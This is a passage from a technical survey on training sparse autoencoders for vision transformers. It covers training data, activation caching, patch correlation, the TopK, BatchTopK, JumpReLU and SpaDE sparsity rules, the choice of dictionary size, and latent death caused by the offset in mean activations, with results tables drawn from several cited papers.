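| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stevens and colleagues | ImageNet, patches | 100 million vectors | Birds (CUB) and scenes (ADE20K), by example |
| Pach and colleagues | ImageNet, CLS tokens | 410 million vectors, about 320 passes | Mainly ImageNet |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CC3M, final embeddings | About 90 million vectors, 30 passes | ImageNet, and faces from CelebA |
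| Wittenmayer and colleagues | CC12M, patches | About 2 billion vectors per pass, 3 passes | ImageNet, Places365, COCO and several segmentation datasets |
| Pahuja and colleagues | BIOSCAN-5M | All images in the collection | Species-labelled images from the same collection |

### Replacing web images with ImageNet

The CFM paper comes close to a controlled test of the image set. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained their main model on CC12M. To compare designs, they also trained several, including the default, on ImageNet alone. The main model and the default ImageNet model have the same encoder, smoothing step, dictionary size and sparsity. The paper does not state how long the ImageNet runs lasted, so the amount of training may also differ.

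| Measure | Trained on CC12M | Trained on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet classification accuracy (%) | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| Places365 scene classification accuracy (%) | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Segmentation overlap, average of eight benchmarks (%) | 41.3 | 41.4 |
| Locality on object parts (PartImageNet) | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| Locality on COCO-Stuff | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| Consistency on object parts (PartImageNet) | 15.3 | 15.4 |
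| Consistency on COCO-Stuff | 13.1 | 13.2 |
| C² score, measured on ImageNet | 0.465 | 0.561 |

Locality is the best overlap between a latent's active area and a human-labelled region. Consistency is high when a latent matches the same kind of region across images. The C² score uses DINOv2 to measure how similar a latent's active regions are to one another.

Classification and segmentation scores barely changed, although CC12M supplied roughly eight times as many images. The largest difference on any single segmentation benchmark was 0.6 points. These tasks mostly involve common objects and scenes, so a test on rare subjects might give a different result. They also measure whether the SAE keeps useful information, which two quite different dictionaries could do equally well. The paper does not compare the atoms, so the two dictionaries may overlap much less than their scores suggest.

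Only the C² score changed substantially, rising by 0.096, which the researchers attribute to training and testing on the same dataset. By comparison, changing the average number of active latents from 6 to 128 changed the score by only 0.020 among the ImageNet-trained SAEs. Readers comparing an SAE trained on ImageNet with one trained on web images could therefore mistake the effect of the training images for a better design.

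### Using a dictionary on new images

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on CC3M and tested on ImageNet, so all their ImageNet results measure transfer. With 64 active latents, a TopK SAE left 17.2% of the variance unexplained, and an ImageNet classifier made the same prediction from the reconstruction as from the original embedding 93.0% of the time. With 256 active latents, the figures were 1.1% and 98.7%. A dictionary built from web images can therefore represent ImageNet well, but without an equivalent SAE trained on ImageNet, we can't calculate how much accuracy was lost by training on different images.

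The same researchers also trained SAEs on the captions in CC3M instead of its images. This is a much bigger change of training data, but CLIP places captions and images in a shared space, so each SAE can be tested on both. In the version that weights all levels of its Matryoshka loss equally, the image-trained SAE left 0.2% of the variance unexplained on ImageNet images and 2.6% on captions. The text-trained SAE left 0.1% on captions and 1.5% on images. Zaigrajew and colleagues concluded that text-trained SAEs generalize better. The evidence is thin, because in their other version the text-trained SAE has identical results for images and captions to the third decimal, which looks like a copying error. All these SAEs are also very dense, which makes good reconstruction easier.

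Reconstruction scores depend on the test images as well as the SAE, so a higher score on a different dataset does not necessarily mean a better SAE. Wittenmayer and colleagues report about 73% of variance explained in their CC12M training run, and about 85% on ImageNet for an SAE with the same size and sparsity. If both figures use the same definition of variance explained, ImageNet's activations are probably easier to reconstruct than those of a more varied web collection.

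Some latents that are dead on the training images become active on new ones. The reconstruction loss has not recently corrected these latents, so their activity doesn't show that they represent useful concepts.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a latent keeps its meaning on new images either. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2's dictionary for a Brazil latent and found one that was active on their Brazilian pictures, but its strongest ImageNet examples were lamps. Anyone who had looked only at the Brazilian pictures would have misnamed it. Their ImageNet-trained CLIP dictionary transferred more successfully to a separate collection of bird photographs, where suppressing a latent for blue feathers changed the classifier's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. ImageNet has dozens of bird categories, so this is a fairly easy transfer, and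 the evidence consists of selected examples. Before using a dictionary on a new collection, it makes sense to inspect each important latent's top images from both the old and new collections.

### Vectors, passes and storage

The number of training vectors is a poor measure of their variety. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues trained on CLS vectors for 100,000 steps of 4,096 vectors each. That is 410 million vectors, but ImageNet has only 1.28 million CLS vectors, so training made about 320 passes over them. Stevens and colleagues used 100 million patch vectors, which is less than one pass over ImageNet's patches and averages 78 patches per image.

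Repeated passes improve the fit but add no new examples. If a dictionary has $n$ latents and trains on $N$ different vectors, each latent is active on an average of

$$\frac{N \times L0}{n}$$

of them. For Pach and colleagues' largest CLS dictionary, with 65,536 latents and 20 active at a time, this gives about 390 images per latent, whether training lasts for one pass or 320. Many latents will be active on far fewer, since a small number of common ones raise the average.

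The number of different vectors also determines the storage needed. A vector of 768 numbers takes up 3,072 bytes in the usual 32-bit format.

| Stored activations from one layer | Number of vectors | Size at 32 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, CLS only | 1.28 million | 3.9 GB |
| ImageNet, four patches per image | 5.1 million | 16 GB |
| The sample used by Stevens and colleagues | 100 million | 307 GB |
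| ImageNet, all 197 tokens | 252 million | 775 GB |
| CC12M, all patches, 512 dimensions | About 2 billion | 4.1 TB |

Storing 16-bit numbers would halve these sizes, and storing all 12 layers would multiply them by 12. Stevens and colleagues saved their vectors in 32-bit format and suggested lower precision as future work.

Storing (caching) activations means the encoder processes each image only once. This helps most when training reuses the same vectors many times. Without a cache, Pach and colleagues would have had to run a large vision transformer about 410 million times instead of 1.28 million. Caching also helps when researchers compare many settings. Stevens and colleagues list three sparsity penalties and three learning rates, and all nine combinations could use the same stored activations.

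The alternative is to run the encoder during training and discard the activations after use. This needs almost no disk space and suits a very large collection that will be used only once or twice. It also allows a fresh random crop of each image on every pass, while a cache repeats the same vectors. However, the encoder must be run again for every additional pass and every additional SAE trained separately. Several SAEs can share the same encoder run if they are trained side by side on the same activations.

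### Why patches from one image are not independent

Because neighbouring patches resemble each other, a second patch from one image adds less information than a patch from another image would. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the size of the effect. If $m$ measurements from one image all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, they are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

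independent measurements for estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.1, all 196 patches are worth 9.6 independent ones, while four patches are worth 3.1. Four patches per image would then provide about a third of the information for 2% of the storage. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and learning a dictionary is harder than estimating an average. Still, the calculation suggests that a fixed budget of vectors usually goes further when it covers more images with fewer patches from each.

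Small objects are the exception. If an object covers two of the 196 patches, a random sample of four includes part of it only about 4% of the time. Drawing a new sample on each pass reduces this problem, but that isn't possible if the cache contains only the first sample.

Correlated patches also matter within a training batch. Wittenmayer and colleagues used batches of 16,268 patches from just 83 images. A batch of 16,384 patches drawn at random from all of ImageNet would include about 16,300 different images. With only 83, each update depends heavily on what those images show. BatchTopK adds another dependence because it shares a fixed number of active latents across the batch, so a few complicated images can leave fewer for the others.

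Shuffling across images reduces this problem. With a cache, the training program can read vectors in random order, but scattered reads from disk are slow, so a common compromise is to load large blocks and shuffle within them. When the encoder runs during training, the program can keep a buffer of activations in memory, draw random batches from it and refill it as it empties. For the Base model, a buffer with all the patches of 10,000 images takes about 6 GB.

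The same dependence weakens some validation tests. Wittenmayer and colleagues held out 10% of their patches. If they chose these patches at random, the training set contained about 176 patches from the same image as a typical validation patch. A good result would show that the SAE can reconstruct new patches from training images. Holding out whole images tests whether it can reconstruct new images, and holding out a whole collection is an even stricter test.

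### What small experiments can establish

A few hundred images are enough to check that the code works, or to find a counterexample to a claim that a method always succeeds, but they are too few to judge a full dictionary. For example, if an SAE has 8,192 latents and 20 are active per CLS vector, each latent would be active an average of 0.7 times across 300 images. Even if every latent were working and equally likely to activate, about 48% would be inactive on all 300 images and look dead.

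One ImageNet category has about 1,300 images, which raises the average to 3.2 activations per latent, and ten categories raise it to 32. Training on patches gives much higher counts but adds no new scenes. A small image set can still support a fair comparison between two training rules if both use the same images and the researchers repeat the runs with different random seeds. A single-category test, such as one used in the dispute over archetypal SAEs, can therefore show how the rules differ in training stability on that category. It can't establish that the same difference would appear with a thousand categories, where the dictionary has far more concepts to cover.

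Narrow image sets also make latents harder to interpret. If every training image shows a fish in water, a latent for fins and a latent for water may be active on the same images. Photographs of boats on water and of fish on plates would separate the two. Training on ten varied categories helps more than training on ten breeds of dog. Testing on images from outside the training categories also helps.

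Even when a dictionary is trained on millions of images, results for one category can be unrepresentative. Wittenmayer and colleagues used their CC12M dictionary to remove objects from a captioning model's output, testing 80 images for each COCO object category. For cats, suppressing the relevant latents succeeded in 78.0% of cases, compared with 18.6% for a baseline that used CLIP's embedding of the word. For forks, the latents succeeded in only 24% of cases and the baseline in 61.9%. Across all images, the latents led by just 5 percentage points, compared with 59 points for cats.

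## How sparsity is enforced and how large the dictionary is

The sparsity rule, which limits the latents active for each vector, and the size of the dictionary both affect whether a latent can represent a concept found in the training images. The four common sparsity rules start from the same pre-activations, $v = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$, but differ in which entries of $v$ they set to zero.

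### Four sparsity rules

ReLU with an L1 penalty gives each latent the value $z_i = \max(0, v_i)$ and adds $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ to the loss. The designer fixes $\lambda$, and the number of active latents varies from input to input. The known fault is shrinkage, because the penalty makes every active value too small. Suppose a concept has strength $a$ and a single atom of length 1 represents it. Training then minimizes

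$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

and the minimum lies at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strong concept falls from 3.0 to 2.8, a weak one falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and anything below 0.2 disappears. A good $\lambda$ for one encoder may also be wrong for another. Doubling the length of every activation quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the same $\lambda$ then gives a denser SAE.

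TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations of each vector and has no penalty to shrink them. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, first remove negative values with ReLU, while Chatzoudis and colleagues keep the $k$ values of largest magnitude, so a latent can also be negative and subtract its atom. The main drawback of TopK is that it allots the same number of latents to every vector, whether it comes from a blank wall or a crowded street. A TopK SAE also adapts to the $k$ used in training, and reconstruction error rose when Jacquier and colleagues kept more latents at test time. Competition for the $k$ places can also leave some latents dead.

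BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $B$ vectors. The average number of active latents is still $k$, but a complicated image can use more and a plain one fewer. This makes an image's latents depend on the rest of its batch, so implementations usually switch after training to a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

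$$z_i = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } v_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Pre-activations above a latent's threshold $\theta_i$ keep their full size, and each image is encoded independently of the others. Training usually penalizes the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations. The thresholds are hard to learn because a tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually has no effect, so the gradient is almost always zero. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient that counts only pre-activations within a small range around the threshold. The designer has to choose the width of that range and the weight of the penalty.

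### A plain image and a cluttered one

Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a balloon against the sky and one of a busy street. The SAE has six latents and $k = 2$. The upper rows show the pre-activations, and the lower rows show which latents each rule keeps.

| Latent | Balloon photograph | Street photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balloon | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Sky | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tree | 0.3 | 1.8 |
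| Person | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 2.2 |
| Shop sign | 0 | 1.2 |
| *ReLU keeps* | four latents | all six |
| *TopK keeps* | balloon, sky | person, bicycle |
| *BatchTopK keeps* | balloon | person, bicycle, tree |
| *JumpReLU keeps (all thresholds at 1.0)* | balloon | person, bicycle, tree, shop sign |

TopK and BatchTopK both keep four values in total, but TopK keeps a weak sky latent (0.6) where BatchTopK keeps a strong tree latent (1.8). If the atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared error is the sum of the squared discarded values, which is 4.98 for TopK and 2.10 for BatchTopK.

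The street photograph's gain depends on the other image in the batch. If that image had pre-activations of 3.5, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.5, the four largest values in the batch would be 3.5, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.6, so the street photograph would keep only its person latent.

### Each rule suits a different geometry

A latent represents one concept cleanly only if it is active on that concept's vectors and no others. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the region in which a latent can be active under each rule. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. With TopK, the latent's activation must also be among the $k$ largest, which narrows the region to a set of wedges around certain directions. Concepts then have to differ in direction,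 and because $k$ is fixed, they should all need about the same number of latents.

Real concepts may not meet these conditions. Some may share a direction and differ only in length, and some may need more dimensions than others. In language models, researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while the truth of a statement seems to need only one. Hindupur and colleagues tested both problems on artificial clusters. For a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of at most 0.5. (F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that belong to the concept with the share of the concept that the latent covers. A perfect score is 1.) When clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions.

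Their alternative, SpaDE, gives each latent a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and scores the latent by its squared distance from the input:

$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}(s), \qquad s_i = -\lambda \|x - w_i\|_2^2$$

Here $\lambda$ scales the distances. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing $\tau$ so that the remaining values sum to 1. In the example above, it would keep only the balloon latent for one photograph, with a value of 1, and the person and bicycle latents for the street photograph, with values of 0.7 and 0.3. The number of active latents adapts to each image without a chosen $k$, but it still depends on the scale of the scores. If the street scores were three times as large, only the person latent would stay active.

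Hindupur and colleagues trained all four kinds of SAE on DINOv2's Base model with registers. They used ten ImageNet classes with about 1,500 images each and trained on all 261 tokens of every image for 50 passes. They then compared the five latents with the highest F1 scores for each class. SpaDE's latents scored best for every class and perfectly for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Pairs of latents that were active together were common in the other three SAEs and rarer in SpaDE. SpaDE also had latents for parts such as fins, hands and stairs.

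This result comes from unusually small dictionaries, with 200 latents each for 768-dimensional activations (an expansion factor of 0.26). The ten classes were very different and probably form well-separated clusters, which favours a distance-based method. Scoring latents by class label also penalises any that several classes share, such as one for grass, even if their meaning is clear. The geometric argument explains why changing the sparsity rule can change which concepts an SAE finds, but it remains unclear whether SpaDE finds better ones in a dictionary of thousands of latents.

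### Softening the fixed budget

Two proposals from 2026 address the rigidity of TopK. Jacquier and colleagues keep the budget and add an off-support penalty, which is the sum of the positive values that TopK discards. In the street photograph, it would push down the tree latent's value of 1.8 if TopK selects that latent for another image in the batch. Without this condition, the penalty would kill many rarely used latents. The penalty excludes the values that TopK keeps, so it does not shrink them directly.

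Their other penalty is the sum of the values divided by the length of their vector, $\|a\|_1 / \|a\|_2$. If $m$ values are equal and the rest are zero, this ratio is $\sqrt{m}$, so its square estimates the effective number of active latents. For the two photographs above, the squares are 1.5 and 4.3. Lowering the ratio concentrates the representation in fewer latents, while shrinking all the values by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged.

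They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a ViT trained on class labels, with three random seeds per setting. These are the ImageNet results, with monosemanticity averaged over latents:

| Encoder | k | R2, plain TopK | Monosemanticity, plain TopK | With off-support penalty | With ratio penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP Large | 32 | 0.775 | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
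| CLIP Large | 64 | 0.824 | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| CLIP Large | 128 | 0.873 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.432 |
| SigLIP 2 | 32 | 0.774 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP 2 | 64 | 0.827 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| SigLIP 2 | 128 | 0.871 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.561 |
| Supervised ViT Large | 32 | 0.776 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| Supervised ViT Large | 64 | 0.808 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
| Supervised ViT Large | 128 | 0.839 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 |

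The off-support penalty changed R2 by at most 0.004. For CLIP, it raised monosemanticity at $k = 64$ slightly above the score without the penalty at $k = 32$, so it helped about as much as halving $k$ but without the loss of reconstruction. The ratio penalty improved monosemanticity less but made the SAE more tolerant of a different $k$ at test time. With either penalty, keeping extra latents no longer raised the error, and with the ratio penalty, dropping latents also raised it less.

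Part of the measured gain may come from how the penalties were tuned and scored. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty that gave the highest monosemanticity on validation images, and they computed the score with the same encoder that the SAE was trained on, whereas Pach and colleagues used an independent one. However, a check with class labels supports the result. For CLIP at $k = 32$, the off-support penalty raised the average share of a latent's active images that belong to its most common class from 22.0% to 27.8%.

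In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the budget and use sparsemax, as SpaDE does. Their SAE compares the input with every dictionary vector through learned projections, like an attention layer, and applies sparsemax to the similarity scores. It trains on reconstruction error alone. Using CLIP's Base model, 49,152 latents and ImageNet images, they tested how well CLIP classifies ImageNet when the SAE is limited to the ten latents most often active for each class. Accuracy was 22.2% for a ReLU SAE and 42.1% for theirs. Adding only the attention design to the ReLU SAE gave 24.1%, while adding only sparsemax gave 39.7%, so most of the gain came from sparsemax.

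With all latents available, the gap was much smaller: 63.7% for ReLU and 65.1% for the sparsemax SAE, against 67.3% for CLIP itself. The sparsemax SAE's average monosemanticity score was 0.35, about twice the ReLU SAE's 0.16, but the ReLU SAE left less variance unexplained (9.8% against 12.9%). Wang and colleagues took the rival methods' settings from earlier papers instead of tuning them, which may exaggerate the sparsemax SAE's advantage. Their sparsity figures are also hard to reconcile. They set $k$ to 32 for the TopK SAE but report that 96.6% of its 49,152 latents are zero, which would leave about 1,670 active. They may have counted a latent as active if it was active anywhere in an image.

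### Do image encoders need more active latents than language models?

SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 typically have 12 to 74 active latents per token. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (*Prisma*, 2025) found far higher numbers when they trained SAEs on every layer of a CLIP Base model with 32-pixel patches, which has 49 patch tokens and a CLS token. The table gives L0 in the residual stream, with the share of variance explained in brackets. Each SAE has 49,152 latents, and layers are numbered from 0.

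| Layer | ReLU, all tokens | CLS token in the same SAE | ReLU, patches only | ReLU, CLS only | TopK, CLS only, k = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,111 (98.6%) | 40 | 989 (99%) | 935 (82%) | 64 (90%) |
| 2 | 718 (90.6%) | 10 | 1,008 (99%) | 712 (96%) | 64 (96%) |
| 5 | 1,954 (98.1%) | 229 | 966 (99%) | 507 (94%) | 64 (93%) |
| 8 | 1,571 (98.2%) | 791 | 965 (99%) | 623 (76%) | 64 (87%) |
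| 10 | 1,293 (98.4%) | 1,010 | 89 (72%) | 534 (74%) | 64 (86%) |
| 11 | 1,405 (98.4%) | 1,189 | 829 (99%) | 386 (65%) | 64 (84%) |

For SAEs on an older DINO model, L0 ranged from 507 to 1,105. Joseph and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: images may contain denser information than text, a large patch may hold many concepts, CLS and patch tokens may have different needs, or training methods borrowed from language models may not suit vision.

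Their own results suggest that the ReLU SAEs used hundreds of latents mainly because of how they were trained. On CLS tokens, TopK with 64 latents explained at least as much variance as ReLU with several hundred at ten of the twelve layers, and one percentage point less at the other two. The CLS token therefore does not need hundreds of latents for this level of reconstruction. The ReLU runs also had almost no pressure towards sparsity. In the patch-only SAEs, $\lambda$ was at most 0.0000003 at every layer except layer 10, where it was 0.0001. L0 fell to 89 at that layer, but the explained variance also fell to 72%. The CLS-only SAEs may also have had too little training. One pass over ImageNet in batches of 4,096 CLS vectors is only about 313 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 200.

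It is also hard to argue that the encoder's activations require an L0 above 768. With a positive and a negative atom for each of the 768 axes, an SAE could reconstruct any activation exactly using at most 768 active latents, so an SAE that uses 1,500 has gained nothing from sparsity, however well it reconstructs.

Patch size may still matter. Lim and colleagues measured an L0 of 149 at the same depth in a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches, compared with 1,293 here. The penalties also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of patch size. Training otherwise identical SAEs on both models and comparing L0 at equal R2 would test it.

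The evidence on token types is mixed, since the CLS token's L0 rises with depth in the all-token SAEs but falls in the CLS-only ReLU SAEs. The TopK column is easier to interpret because L0 is constant. There, 64 active latents explain 96% of the variance at layer 2 and 84% at layer 11. This is consistent with the CLS token varying little between images at first and gathering more information later. If so, using the same $k$ for every layer would give a poorer fit in late layers.

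Joseph and colleagues also saw latents with several meanings in their TopK SAEs and suggested that $k$ might need to exceed 128. Raising $k$ may not help, because monosemanticity fell for all three encoders each time Jacquier and colleagues doubled $k$ in their sweep.

### How k and dictionary size trade off

Raising $k$ or adding latents usually improves reconstruction, but raising $k$ makes the average latent active on more images, while adding latents makes it active on fewer. With 8,192 latents and $k = 32$, the average latent is active on about 5,000 of ImageNet's images. With $k = 128$, it is active on about 20,000, roughly the number of images in 15 categories, so it must cover a broader concept or several unrelated ones.

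The best latents in the SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained became more monosemantic as the dictionary grew, though most of the improvement came from the first increases in size. At layer 22 of CLIP's Large model, the best monosemanticity score was 0.88 with an expansion factor of 8 and 0.92 with a factor of 16. Larger dictionaries also take more memory and compute. At a factor of 64, an SAE on 768-dimensional activations has about 75 million weights, almost as many as the Base encoder it is meant to explain. Larger dictionaries also tend to split broad concepts into narrow ones, a problem that nested dictionaries are meant to solve.

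Because $k/n$ sets how often latents are active, it also directly affects some measures of quality, such as class purity, the share of a latent's active images that belong to one category. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per category. At $k = 32$ and 8,192 latents, a latent of average frequency is active on 195 images, so at most 26% of them can belong to one category. Raising $k$ to 128 lowers this limit to 6%. Class purity is therefore a poor way to tell which of two SAEs has clearer latents if they differ in $k/n$.

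Wang and colleagues tried to find a good $k$ by measuring how many latents their sparsemax SAE used. It used 24 on average, so they retrained the other SAEs with $k = 24$ instead of 32. On a dataset of food photographs, accuracy with all latents rose from 75.4% to 75.6% for BatchTopK but fell from 55.0% to 47.7% for TopK. With only ten latents per class, TopK's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 42.9%. The best $k$ evidently depends on the sparsity rule and the intended use.

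| Study | Rule | Sparsity setting | Latents | Learning rate | Amount of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pach and colleagues | BatchTopK | k = 20 | 1 to 64 times the dimension | 16/(125√n) | 100,000 steps |
| Jacquier and colleagues | TopK | k = 32, 64 or 128 | 8,192 | 0.0001 | 50 passes |
| Joseph and colleagues | ReLU and TopK | Range of λ; k = 64 or 128 | 64 times the dimension | Range from 0.00001 to 0.1 | 1 pass |
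| Wang and colleagues | Sparsemax | Set by the data | 64 times the dimension | 0.0003 | 2.6 million patches |
| Hindupur and colleagues | ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU, SpaDE | Range | 200 | 0.0005; 0.001 for JumpReLU | 50 passes |

For a first run on CLS tokens, a $k$ between 20 and 64 and an expansion factor of 8 to 16 are reasonable starting values. Patch tokens may need a higher $k$, but the sweeps covered here don't show how much higher.

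The fixed learning rates in the table are all between 0.0001 and 0.001. The formula used by Pach and colleagues lowers the rate as the dictionary grows, from 0.004 for 1,024 latents to 0.0014 for 8,192 and 0.0005 for 65,536. Adam, the usual optimizer, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. A typical entry in an atom of length 1 with 768 dimensions is about 0.036, so a rate of 0.001 changes it by about 3% per step, while a rate of 0.1 would overwrite it. The best rate also depends on the sparsity rule. In the DINOv2 test by Hindupur and colleagues, JumpReLU needed twice the rate of the other three, so comparing rules at a single learning rate can disadvantage some of them.

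## Why latents die and how to prevent it

Too high a learning rate or sparsity penalty can kill latents during training. Simon and colleagues found that, in many networks, most latents are already dead before the first training step, because the average activation is large compared with the differences between inputs. This helps explain why a recipe that works on language models can leave most of a vision dictionary unused.

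### A constant shift and a varying signal

At the start of training, each latent $i$ has a random encoder direction $w_i$ of length 1, and the biases are zero. If $\mu$ is the average activation, the latent's pre-activation for an input $x$ splits into two terms:

$$v_i(x) = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input. Only the signal depends on what the image shows.

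Suppose that one of 768 dimensions has a value close to 1,000 for every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension is shifted by +10, and one with a weight of −0.01 by −10. The signal from the other dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1, and the largest of 100,000 draws from a normal distribution is about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. The first latent is therefore active on every token and the second on none. A typical weight is about 0.036, so most shifts are larger than 10 in size. Only about 9% of the latents have a weight small enough for their activity to depend on the input.

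Simon and colleagues measure the problem with outlier severity:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. In the example, $\gamma$ is about 36. The offset can also be spread across several dimensions. Ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each would give the same $\gamma$.

### Two routes to death

The derivation starts from the fact that, in high dimensions, the dot product of a random direction with a fixed vector is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ across latents, while a typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across inputs.

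A latent dies by the first route if its pre-activation is negative for every input. To survive a negative shift, it needs at least one input whose signal outweighs the shift. Among $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations above zero, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A latent with a shift below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ is dead, and the share of latents with such a shift is

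$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The dimension $d$ cancels, so the same formula applies to small and large encoders.

The second route affects TopK SAEs, in which a latent with positive pre-activations still dies if it never ranks among the $k$ largest. When $\gamma$ is high, the shifts differ so much between latents that nearly the same $k$ latents win for every input. To join them, a latent has to exceed a bar of $t_k\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. Its best signal adds at most about $C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ to its shift, which gives

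$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

This share already includes the latents that are never positive, so the two results should not be added together.

With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 5$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.85. The first formula gives $\Phi(-0.85)$, so about 20% of the latents are never positive. The second gives $\Phi(1.57)$, so about 94% are never selected, including that 20%. The other 74% or so are sometimes positive but never selected, and about 6% of all latents are alive.

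| γ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 | Living latents out of 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8% | 84% | about 1,300 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 135 |
| 30 | 44% | 99% | about 94 |
| Upper limit | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

At the upper limit, the same 64 latents are active for every input and mostly represent the average activation. A larger dictionary helps little. At $\gamma = 5$, the formula predicts that increasing the number of latents sixfold, to 49,152, would raise the number of live latents only from about 480 to about 760.

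### Where the formulas hold

Both formulas describe an untrained SAE with random weights and zero biases. The TopK formula also assumes that the selected latents hardly change from input to input, and it matches experiments closely only when $\gamma$ is above about 3.

The formula for permanently negative latents assumes that signals follow a normal distribution. If extreme values are more common than this assumption implies, a few inputs can activate latents that the formula predicts are dead. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations above zero instead of the expected 4.3. Simon and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an upper limit on how many latents are dead. It is a close estimate when the activations' excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a normal distribution, is below about 0.3.

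The derivation also treats the $N$ inputs as independent, but patches from the same image are not. This makes little difference, because $C$ changes slowly with $N$. If 100,000 patches are equivalent to only 10,000 independent inputs, $C$ falls to 3.72, and the predictions at $\gamma = 5$ rise from 20% to 23% and from 94% to 95%.

### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first tested the mechanism on artificial activations, where they could change only the offset. Latent death rose steadily with $\gamma$. It followed the same curves when they held the average fixed and changed the spread, and the pattern held for dictionaries of 10 to 100 times the input dimension and for $k$ from 5 to 100. This is good evidence that the offset causes the deaths.

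They then measured $\gamma$ and initial death rates in 454 model–layer pairs from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for permanently negative latents and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top $k$. A value of 1 would mean that layers with a higher $\gamma$ always had a higher death rate. The formulas have no adjustable parameters to fit to these layers.

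Vision models accounted for 121 of the pairs. These models were two sizes of DINOv2, two sizes of its successor DINOv3, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. None was a CLIP or SigLIP model, so the size of the problem in those encoders is still unmeasured. All the vision activations came from CIFAR-10, which contains 32-pixel photographs in ten categories. More varied images would probably increase the spread of the activations and so lower $\gamma$.

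The table gives the share of latents that never reached the top 64 in an untrained SAE with 8,192 latents. For each model, it shows the layer where most latents remained dead after centering.

| Model | Layer | Original activations | After centering | After whitening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 Base | 1 | 54.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 Large | 1 | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3 Base | 1 | 86.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
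| DINOv3 7B | 1 | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 4 | 61.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The problem affects JumpReLU SAEs as well as TopK SAEs. After 100,000 training steps, 62.8% of the JumpReLU latents were dead on DINOv2 Large and 67.7% were dead on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Centering reduced both figures to zero.

### How token length hides the offset

Vision transformers need an extra step before $\gamma$ is reliable, because their token vectors differ greatly in length. Lengthening a token multiplies all its initial pre-activations by the same number, so their signs and order stay the same. Differences in length therefore don't affect which latents are dead at the start, but they inflate the standard deviations, which makes $\gamma$ look too low.

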